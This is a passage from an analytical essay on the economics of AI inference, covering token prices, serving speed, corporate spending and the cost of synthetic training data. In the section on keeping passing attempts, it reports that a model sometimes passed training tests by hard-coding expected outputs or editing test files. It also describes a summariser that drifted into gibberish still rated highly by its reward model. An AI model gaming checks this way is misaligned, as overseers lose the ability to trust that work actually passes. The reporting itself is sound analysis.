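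Epoch AI also doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure, because he read the slopes from a few points on company charts. OpenAI's original charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes, but Ord found a version with relative scales that supports his reading. The stronger objection is that RL methods improve. In a comparison at much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one RL method as with another. If the slope in Ord's charts doubled, extra RL compute would be as effective as extra inference compute, and developers could then get more of their gains from a one-off training cost.

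GPT-5.5 has since improved on GPT-5, but that does not settle the question, because Ord had allowed for another jump or two from RL and developers rarely disclose how much RL compute they use.

Falling costs and better RL explain only part of the rise in token use, because models have also taken on bigger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more tokens on the same job. An AI agent that rewrites a whole program uses far more tokens than one that fixes a single line, even if it does the same amount of reasoning at each step. Redwood thinks that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable inference scaling. If it is right, a rising bill may mean that customers are getting more work done, and the useful comparison is with what a person would charge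 for the same job.

### What a developer with few chips can do

If Ord is right, a shortage of chips hurts a developer when it serves customers as well as when it trains a model. Suppose Birch has had a tenth of Ash's RL compute and their models are otherwise the same. By Ord's estimate, Birch's model needs about three times as many tokens to give an equally good answer. If Birch also has a tenth as many chips for serving customers, it could give answers of that quality to only about a thirtieth as many people. It could still match Ash on a few difficult problems by letting its model reason for longer, so a good result on a small benchmark is weak evidence of how many customers it could serve.

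Catching up through RL would also become harder. DeepSeek followed o1 with R1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. Followers could catch up this way partly because RL still needed little compute. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, each further step will take them as much compute as a large training run.

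Epoch AI's estimates are more encouraging for followers, but they still imply a delay. If the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would need 12 to 17 months before it could serve today's best performance to as many people as the leader does now. Open-weight models have recently matched the leaders' scores in four to six months, when costs would have fallen only about two- or threefold. A follower can therefore match the leader's score long before it can serve as many people. Cheaper inference also helps the leader, which can serve more people or offer a better model by the time the follower catches up.

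A developer that releases an open-weight model does not need chips to serve it, because customers run the model on their own chips or on chips rented from a cloud provider. The developer still needs compute for experiments and RL, and it gives up much of the revenue from serving the model.

Pretraining a frontier model takes a huge number of closely connected chips, but inference for separate customer requests can run on separate machines. A developer that cannot build a giant data centre is therefore at less of a disadvantage in serving customers than in pretraining.

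Memory can also limit inference more than arithmetic does. An inference index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed. If memory is the main limit, Huawei's shortfall against Nvidia in 2028 could be closer to the projected 11-fold gap in memory supply than to the 100-fold gap in computing power. That would help Chinese developers, although Nvidia's memory is probably also faster.

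The shortage extends well beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than efficiency and that even record spending isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI expects that if these trends continue, a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Followers could win some of those customers if they have enough chips to serve them or offer models that customers can run elsewhere.

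## How fast are the price and speed of inference improving?

People use "the price of inference" for several quantities that can move in different directions, so the best models can get more expensive to use while most AI work gets cheaper. Suppose that last year the AI company Ash charged $10 per million tokens for its best model, which used 100,000 tokens to fix a typical software bug, so each fix cost $1. This year Ash sells a small model that fixes bugs just as well for $2 per million tokens. It writes more before it answers and uses 200,000 tokens, so a fix costs 40 cents. Ash still charges $10 per million tokens for its newest model, but customers give it much bigger jobs, which use 500,000 tokens and cost $5 each.

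The price per token at fixed capability has fallen by 80% and the price of a completed task by 60%, while the typical bill for the newest model has risen fivefold. We can't work out Ash's own costs from these figures. Ash may charge several times what it spends on chips, or it may lose money on every answer.

### Price per token

Until 2026, developers rarely changed a model's price after release. Instead, they released better models at similar prices, so tracking the prices of existing models misses most of the improvement. To measure how much it misses, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices for text and code models with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year.

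Zhu then estimated the price of constant capability with a regression:

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the posted price of listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, and $\beta$ is the premium for a more capable model. The month effect $\delta_t$ tracks the price of a model whose capability stays the same. Over the period, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but the models became much more capable, and Zhu values that gain at 0.58 a year. The log price at constant capability therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall in price of about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%).

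Whether prices fell depends on the months examined. From February to December 2025 the index fell by about 56%. From January to July 2026 it rose by about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Half of the total fall came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. Starting the window a month later, which leaves out the February drop, lowers the annual rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 would raise it to 0.73, but Zhu switched from archived web pages to live prices that month and almost all the listings changed, so the extra fall may come from the switch.

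The capability scale is also uncertain. It rests on ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six of the nine that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the distances between them and lowers the estimated premium for capability. Under one standard correction for measurement error, the annual fall shrinks from 53% to 30%. Across all of Zhu's main variants, it ranges from 29% to 59%, and two of the six intervals include no fall.

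Earlier price falls were much larger. According to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Token prices probably did fall more slowly after 2024, because method alone doesn't explain the difference between this estimate and Zhu's. The AI Index estimate tracks the cheapest model at a fixed level of capability, while Zhu averages over the whole market, but even the cheapest price in Zhu's data for models above a fixed level fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level.

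### Price of a completed task

A cheaper token saves little if the model needs more of them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore priced whole benchmarks, multiplying the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted

$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

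At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ each year. From April 2024 to November 2025, that factor was 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7 on competition mathematics. It was 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but this estimate comes from only 13 data points and its uncertainty interval includes rising costs.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate is higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 47% each quarter, or about 13-fold each year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell faster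 in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* cautions that Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part of its five-year trend.

Both teams found that difficult tasks got cheaper fastest. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of achieving the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first but by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, the premium doesn't last long, because after three months customers can buy the same result for about a third of the price.

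Zhu found no reliable fall in the price per task, but that is weak evidence against the other two studies. The token counts in that part of the study come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

The headline price of a token can be a poor guide to what an AI agent costs to run. An agent re-reads its instructions and earlier work at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have already processed and stored. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3. At the low reasoning setting, stored input was 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output was 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Halving the price of output would therefore cut the bill by about 27%,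 and halving the price of stored input would cut it by about 13%. Zhu's index assumes three input tokens for every output token, but these agents read about 27 for every one they write.

Benchmark costs also leave out the retries and human checks that real work needs, so the price of finished work has probably fallen more slowly than the price of a correct answer.

### The bill for the newest model

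The cost of matching an old score fell, but the cost of achieving the best score available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much.

They also estimated how much progress came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when they held cost fixed. Holding cost fixed made much less difference on software and mathematics, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without making each answer much more expensive. A small budget therefore limited customers more on science questions than on coding. In competition mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to test scored about the same as a model from three months earlier that cost $1 to test.

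*Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) shows that the pattern continued. Anthropic cut one of its charges for stored text by 75% when it released Claude Fable 5.1, but the average cost per task on a broad set of tests rose from $3.14 for Fable 5 to $3.69 because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more. Claude Opus 5 cost about two thirds as much as Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol about one third.

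Even as companies' AI bills rise, AI can remain just as affordable compared with human labour. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at the limit of the models' ability, where they succeed about half the time. That share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. This is a reason to expect companies to keep paying for the newest models, provided that checking the work doesn't cost too much.

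### Why inference gets cheaper

To produce one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for every parameter it uses, and the chip has to read those parameters from memory. Developers can cut that work in several ways.

1. **Smaller models.** Better training data and methods let a model with fewer parameters match an older, larger one. Halving the parameters roughly halves both the arithmetic and the reading.
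2. **Mixture-of-experts.** The developer divides much of the model into parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, as in DeepSeek V3. The chips must still hold all of them in memory.
3. **Quantisation.** Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that the chip must read, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Going lower saves more and costs more accuracy.
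4. **Batching.** The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce a token for many customers at the same time.
5. **Speculative decoding.** A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. If it accepts the first three of four guesses and replaces the last, one pass through the large model has produced four tokens instead of one.

New chips then do the same work for less money, and competition can lower the price without any change in cost.

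Developers don't publish their cost per token, so Gundlach and colleagues used the price of open-weight models as a stand-in. Any company can rent chips and sell access to these models, which should keep prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all models. Gundlach and colleagues divided 4.6 by the annual improvement in hardware to estimate the contribution of better software and models. They then divided 5.3 by 4.6 and attributed the remaining factor mainly to competition.

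| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better software and models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, mainly competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The factors multiply to give the total. All of them have wide error margins, and the remainder may include technical improvements that closed developers did not publish. The split still matters for the contest over chips because, on these figures, a developer that never got a better chip would have seen its costs fall about threefold a year.

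Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, makes a much stronger claim, attributing 103.7% of the decline in token prices to productivity, meaning software and model design, and −0.9% to GPU hardware. The paper gives no calculation for either share. Its methods section covers price curves, a test for a break in the trend, a comparison of models' efficiency and a regression of price on training cost, but no breakdown of costs.

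The 103.7% is a residual, so it includes everything the measured inputs don't explain. Since Du's data are prices, that includes any cut in profit margins. Du gives margins a large role, attributing the faster price decline after May 2024 to competition. Du also treats DeepSeek-R1's price of $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1, as proof that the high price of reasoning reflected market power. If Du is right, part of the "software" share reflects lower profit margins.

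The hardware figure is harder to believe. Du's main comparison is a 600-fold fall in price between GPT-3 in June 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. If the cost of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, cheaper hardware alone would have cut the price about fivefold over that period, or about a quarter of the decline on a log scale. Du may have looked at the price of a chip without allowing for how much more work a newer chip does, which would leave the gain from hardware in the residual.

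Du also treats mixture-of-experts as an 18-fold saving, because DeepSeek V3 uses an eighteenth of its parameters at a time. This overstates the saving, since an equally capable conventional model would need far fewer than DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at medium and high scores, while conventional models were still cheaper at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were also newer, so some of their advantage may come from other improvements.

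Software is probably the largest cause of the decline, but saying it explains nearly all of it is an overstatement. In the table above, software accounts for about 70% of the decline on GPQA Diamond and about half on mathematics, measured on a log scale.

### Why speed costs extra

Batching makes tokens cheap, but it also makes each customer wait longer. Suppose Ash runs a model whose parameters take up 40 gigabytes on a chip that can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. For every token, the chip must read the parameters once, plus about half a gigabyte of stored conversation for each customer. With $B$ customers at once, each receives

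$$s = \frac{4000}{40 + 0.5B}$$

tokens per second, and the chip produces $B \times s$ in total. If the chip costs $4 an hour, the results are as follows.

| Customers at once | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | $11.25 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | $0.69 |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | $0.28 |
| 240 | 25 | 6,000 | $0.19 |

Going from 25 to 50 tokens per second raises the cost by half. Going from 50 to 80 multiplies it by 2.5, and going from 80 to 99 multiplies it by 16. No customer can get more than 100 tokens per second from this chip at any price unless Ash shrinks the model, uses speculative decoding or finds faster memory. Real systems spread a large model over many chips and are also limited by arithmetic and communication, but the same trade-off between speed and cost applies.

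Developers that sell a fast mode charge more per token for quicker output from the same model. Specialised chips raise the maximum speed. Cerebras, for example, builds very large processors that keep the model's parameters in on-chip memory, which is much faster to read than off-chip memory. The on-chip memory is small, so a frontier model needs many of these processors, and they are profitable only if enough customers will pay for speed.

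Agents make speed more valuable because each step must wait for the one before. A job that requires a million tokens in sequence takes about 11 hours at 25 tokens per second and three and a half hours at 80. A developer generating training data can usually wait, so it can fill its chips with requests and pay the lowest cost in the table.

Falling prices therefore don't imply that inference is getting faster. Gundlach and colleagues used the price from the cheapest provider of each model, so their trend applies to customers who can tolerate slow service.

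The inference performance of new hardware seems to be improving faster than its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an inference index that counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

### What buyers do with lower prices

Some of the best evidence on actual spending comes from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills for more than 70,000 US businesses. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens at the March 2026 peak and $0.68 by early September, a fall of 41%. Between early August and September, frontier models' share of their usage fell from about 53% to 45%.

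This average can fall even if no developer changes a price. If frontier models cost $1.20 per million tokens and the rest cost $0.30, moving from 53% to 45% frontier usage would lower the average by about 9%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, says that both price cuts and a shift in usage contributed to the fall. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, Anthropic also announced cuts, and companies began to steer employees towards cheaper models by default.

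Vercel, whose gateway lets software developers send requests to many models, saw a stronger shift. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Vercel's average price per token fell by 23% in August 2026. For the typical team that used over 10 million tokens in both July and August, the price fell by only 7.6%, which suggests that most of the drop came from a change in which customers used which models. Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens, up from 13% in April, but accounted for only 14% of spending, so a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much on average. Vercel's users aren't typical, however, and only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform paid for open-weight or Chinese models.

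Cheaper tokens have not reduced total spending for long. The June update of Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reports that the 1% of firms that spend the most per employee had raised that spending by 14% in a month. They cut it by nearly 10% in August. In October it rose by 9%, to a median of $10,200 per employee per month, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The same update reports that token prices fell by 21% in the latest month, while spending rose by 1.65%. If spending on tokens grew at about the same rate as total spending, usage grew by nearly 30%, enough to offset the lower price.

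New uses may favour cheaper models. In October, customer service teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects much of their work to suit fast, inexpensive models. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%.

Buyers also still spend most of their money on the best models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's most expensive lines accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days of becoming available on Vercel, it accounted for a third of customers' spending on OpenAI models there.

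But the premium for better models has shrunk. By one of Zhu's estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the year to February 2025 and 1.9 times as much in the year to July 2026. By the more conservative estimate, the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.6. Anthropic has charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI throughout 2026. Kharazian takes this as a sign of pricing power, but he thinks that power is weakening as OpenAI wins a growing share of usage with lower prices.

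## How do models produce training data, and what does it cost?

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of building models as well as using them, because developers now train new models partly on text that older models wrote. They turned to generated text when good web text ran short. Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, warns in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* that a conventional model starts to get worse after about four passes over the same text, and a mixture-of-experts model after about two.

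Much web text is also unlike the conversations many people have with models. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) estimate in *BeyondWeb* that less than 3% of web text is conversation. They work for DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for other developers, so they have a commercial interest in their claims about the value of generated data.

### Rewriting web pages

In the simplest method, a developer selects web pages, has a model rewrite each one with the same facts in different words, and trains on a mixture of rewritten and original text. In Tramel's example, a sentence about California's electricity in 2019 is reworded but keeps the same year, output and solar share. Other prompts also change the format. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to turn pages into either encyclopedia-style prose or questions and answers. *How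 Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tried tables, tutorials, FAQs and maths problems with worked solutions.

The model can be small because it only reorganises knowledge already in the pages, following prompts that researchers write. Niklaus and colleagues compared generators with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and found little benefit above 1 billion. Maini and colleagues found diminishing returns above 3 billion. A more complicated prompt, which asked the model to plan before rewriting, did work better with a 4-billion-parameter generator. Both teams trained only small models on the results, so a larger generator might be worthwhile for a frontier developer.

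Most of the filtering happens before the model writes anything. Niklaus and colleagues used a classifier that grades pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and counted only 4s and 5s as high quality. They were less strict about the output. In a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites from SmolLM2, the generator they chose, only 68% had complete solutions. Qwen 3, a rival generator, completed all of its solutions, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs in a larger sample began with the same word. Models trained on SmolLM2's more varied text performed better, despite the incomplete solutions. Mixing in original text dilutes the errors and restores some of the variety that rewriting removes.

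Developers already use this method to generate trillions of tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model from the US company Arcee AI. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the model, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten English web text, 1 trillion were in other languages and 0.8 trillion were code. The whole training mix had 20 trillion tokens, so the generated text made up about 40% of it if all of it was used.

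### Writing exercises from seed material

Rewriting web text can't supply much of what the web barely contains, such as step-by-step scientific reasoning. One alternative is to give a strong model a topic and ask for a textbook passage, as Microsoft did for its early Phi models. The strong model then supplies the facts as well as the wording, so its mistakes and gaps pass to the new model. Someone also has to list the topics, and Tramel points out that the list of things a model should know is endless.

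NVIDIA's method for science questions starts from a passage that a person wrote. In Tramel's example, the passage describes the Diels–Alder reaction, a standard way of joining two molecules into a ring. A model reads it and writes a question about what two particular chemicals would produce. The model then answers without seeing the passage, so it has to reason instead of copying. NVIDIA made 9 million examples this way. The passage keeps the question on a real topic but may not contain the answer, so a developer can't rely on it to check the answer. The developer can collect several answers and discard questions on which they disagree, but this won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

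Code is easier to check because a computer can run it. A model can translate a Python function written by a person into C++, and a program can then run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. For Phi-4, a later model, Microsoft also took existing code written by people, had a model write the task that the code would solve, and kept only the pairs that matched.

### Keeping the attempts that pass

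On harder problems, the model's first answer is often wrong, so the developer samples many and keeps the good ones. For example, people might supply a maths problem and its answer, and the model might write eight worked solutions. A program checks the final answers, and the solutions that reach the right one go into the training set. Proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them, can be checked without an answer key, but people or models still have to write enough sensible statements to prove.

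A model can improve by training on its own output because selecting the best attempts adds information. The essay *AI Cannibalism* explains that a model trained on the best of $n$ attempts learns to do in one attempt what previously took $n$ copies.

As problems get harder, a larger share of the solutions that pass the filter is wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. If 10% of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 100 correct solutions and 18 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted data is wrong. If only 1% are correct, it accepts 10 correct solutions and about 20 wrong ones, so about two-thirds is wrong.

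Reinforcement learning uses the same ingredients, but the model learns from its attempts immediately instead of saving them for a successor. The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland describes the method behind DeepSeek's R1 as "guess & check" in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts. In a reinforcement learning environment for programming, people or other models supply a broken program, the tools to repair it and tests to check the repair. The model makes a batch of attempts, learns from their scores and then makes the next batch.

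A flawed scorer does more damage here, because the algorithm reinforces any trick that earns a high score. Hoogland reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests during training by writing the expected outputs into the program or editing the test files. In one evaluation, Claude legitimately made a C++ program seven times as fast, compared with four times for the human baseline. Its further changes broke some of the tests, so it inserted fixed numbers to make them pass, and the final version was slower than the legitimate one. According to a reply, telling the model to write general solutions reduced this behaviour.

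### Feedback from a model

No program can check whether a summary is faithful or an explanation is clear, so developers also use models as judges. In one stage of Phi-4's post-training, a model picked the better answer in each pair, and Phi-4 learned to prefer it. Developers can also collect comparisons from people, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score far more answers than people could read. People supply sample judgements or criteria, and the model applies them to new cases.

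Its mistakes become targets during training. A reply to Hoogland describes an experiment in which a model learned to summarise forum posts. The summaries improved at first, but with too much training they turned into near-gibberish that the reward model still rated highly. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

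Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek did not use reward models for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained almost purely by RL, because it expected the model to exploit them. *AI Cannibalism* recommends combining several judges because they have fewer blind spots in common than one judge has alone.

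### The cost in operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the online textbook chapter *Compute loss surface* breaks these down. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes four. Generating text needs only the forward pass. Tramel therefore writes the total as

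$$C_{\text{total}} = 6\,P_{\text{train}} D_{\text{train}} + 2\,P_{\text{gen}} D_{\text{gen}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters each model uses per token and $D$ is the number of tokens. NVIDIA used a 12-billion-parameter model to write 1.9 trillion tokens for a dataset of 6.3 trillion, which took about $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset takes about $3.0 \times 10^{23}$, so generation adds about 15%.

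The share is even smaller for a frontier model. The first section's example, a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, takes $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. A 3-billion-parameter model could rewrite half of that text with $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a quarter of one percent of the training compute.

The share rises quickly when the generator is large and most of its output fails. If a developer makes $k$ candidates for every token it keeps, generation costs this much relative to one training pass over the accepted data:

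$$\frac{2k\,P_{\text{gen}}}{6\,P_{\text{train}}} = \frac{k}{3}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{gen}}}{P_{\text{train}}}$$

When the model generating the data and the model being trained are the same size, generating four candidates for each accepted token takes about 1.3 times as much compute as training, and generating a hundred takes 33 times as much.

These figures leave out the text that the generating model has to read. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the original documents averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708. Reading takes two operations per parameter per token, as writing does, so each new token takes about 5.5 operations per parameter in total, nearly as many as training a model of the same size on it. The estimate of two operations assumes short inputs. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* treats operations per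 token as proportional to model size only for short contexts, and an agent that has worked for hours has a very long context.

Counting operations also understates chip time, because a model trains on many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. Generation that takes 1.3 times as many operations as training could therefore occupy the chips for considerably more than 1.3 times as long.

### The cost in money

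Ramp's customers were paying $0.68 per million tokens in early September, or $680,000 per trillion. That blended price includes cheap stored input, and output from a strong model costs far more. At an assumed $20 per million output tokens, a trillion would cost $20 million.

A developer with its own generator pays for chips instead. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 hours of H100 time. They estimate that REWIRE, an earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model, needed about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens. Tramel assumes a rental price of $2.50 to $3.00 an hour, which gives these costs:

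| Source of the tokens | Cost per trillion |
|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter generator on rented chips | $76,000–$91,000 |
| Average price paid by Ramp's customers (blended) | $680,000 |
| 70-billion-parameter generator on rented chips | $2.2–$2.6 million |
| Strong model at an assumed $20 per million output tokens | $20 million |

Tramel estimates that a 3-billion-parameter generator on the same chip would cost $14,000 to $35,000 per trillion tokens. The project by Niklaus and colleagues cost more per token with a smaller model, so Tramel's estimates are probably optimistic. Rewriting is cheap even at the project's higher cost. At that rate, a developer could rewrite 15 trillion tokens, Tramel's figure for the usable text in the web archive Common Crawl, for less than $1.5 million.

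Rejected attempts and checking add to the bill. If an attempt costs $g$ to generate and $v$ to check, and a share $a$ of attempts passes, then

$$\text{cost per accepted attempt} = \frac{g + v}{a}$$

Suppose a strong model writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, which costs $2 at the assumed price, and testing each attempt costs another 5 cents. If a quarter of the attempts pass, each accepted attempt costs $8.20. Half an hour of human review at $50 an hour would raise that to $33.20.

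A trillion accepted tokens of this kind would take 10 million attempts and cost $82 million with automatic tests alone, or $332 million with human review. The review would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working full-time for a year. Replacing the reviewers with a reliable automatic checker would save $250 million, while halving the token price would save $40 million.

Developers may need far fewer tokens of this difficult material than of rewritten web text. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of R1 on about 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, or 1 to 10 billion tokens according to a reply to Hoogland. Even at 10 billion tokens, with four candidates per accepted example and a price of $20 per million tokens, generation would cost $800,000, less than 0.2% of the roughly $500 million that a frontier training run costs. RL on long tasks can cost much more, because each update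 needs a large batch of attempts and people have to build the environments.

### Why speed matters apart from price

Web pages can be rewritten in any order, so more chips finish the job sooner, and how long each page takes hardly matters. Niklaus and colleagues made 486 billion tokens in about six days with 100 chips, and 200 chips would have needed about three days.

Rounds of RL are harder to run in parallel, because each round of attempts should come from a model that has learned from the round before. Suppose Ash, the larger of the two imaginary companies, trains an agent for 1,000 successive rounds and each attempt is 100,000 tokens long. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt takes 33 minutes and the 1,000 rounds take about 23 days. At 1,000 tokens per second, an attempt takes 100 seconds and the rounds take about 28 hours. If Ash makes 10,000 attempts per round, it generates a trillion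 tokens at either speed. Buying more chips of the same kind would let it make more attempts per round, but the rounds would take just as long.

Generating tokens faster doesn't speed up the rest of the round. If running the tests and updating the model takes ten minutes per round, that adds seven days to both schedules. Ash then finishes in 30 days at the slow speed and 8 at the fast one, so generating tokens twenty times faster makes training less than four times faster. Developers can start new attempts before a round has finished, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself.

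Generating tokens faster is also difficult. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that the time per token is proportional to the square root of the model's size and inversely proportional to the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip reads its memory. If these relationships held exactly, a twentyfold speedup would require a model 400 times smaller or 8,000 times the bandwidth, so a developer would have to combine several smaller improvements.

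Speed shortens each research cycle. If two developers each spend $20 million on tokens, the one that finishes in 8 days can correct a faulty scorer and start again while the other is still on its first run.

### A model as the source of its successor's data

Hoogland's argument connects these methods. A model that makes many attempts, or reasons for longer, can give better answers than it would give straight away. The developer saves the best answers and trains the next model on them, so that model can produce answers of the same quality with less inference. It can then solve harder problems when it searches for longer itself. Hoogland calls this amortisation, because the developer spends the compute for a long search once and the next model keeps the benefit.

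Suppose Ash's model solves a certain type of problem once in 50 attempts. Ash trains the next model on thousands of these solutions, and it solves such problems once in five attempts. Each new solution now costs a tenth as much, and problems that used to take 500 attempts might take 50. A better model can therefore produce difficult data more cheaply, even if the price of its tokens stays the same.

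Hoogland based this on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on some difficult benchmarks. GPT-4o had generated 50 types of dataset for Phi-4 from human-written seeds. Hoogland predicted that o1 would teach GPT-5 and that GPT-6 would teach itself. Maini and colleagues later noted that OpenAI had highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. This fits the prediction but doesn't show which model generated the data.

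If Hoogland is right, a developer could profit from its most expensive model without selling it, by using it to write training data for cheaper models. A deployed model can also produce data if customers let the developer use their sessions, because they bring real tasks and their reactions show which answers worked. But while chips are serving customers, the developer can't use them to search for solutions to problems it has chosen.

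Commenters reply that Phi-4 did well partly on tasks with checkable answers, and that this may not make a model more capable in general. They add that AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go by playing against itself, had exact rules and a score it couldn't game, and most work has neither. Another commenter points out that Phi-4 learned from a stronger teacher, and that if a model learns only from itself, its text may become less and less varied. Self-teaching therefore depends on something outside the model, such as a test or a proof checker, to supply what the model doesn't know.

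Hoogland also claimed at first that developers without a frontier model would struggle to train the next one. A commenter replied that generated data might make entry easier, since a newcomer could use an open model instead of scraping the web, storing the data and negotiating with publishers. Hoogland accepted that his wording had been too restrictive and said the bottleneck would probably move from collecting data to "running lots of inference to generate high-quality tokens", which would help some developers and hurt others.

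### Who gains when generation gets cheaper

A developer that generates its own data turns compute into data. The benefit of having more chips depends on the kind of data. Both Ash and its smaller rival, Birch, can afford to rewrite the web, and after that extra chips can only produce more versions of the same pages. Extra versions help for a while. Tramel reports that when Moonshot AI built Kimi K2, it found that training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one. But any well-funded developer can afford ten rewrites.

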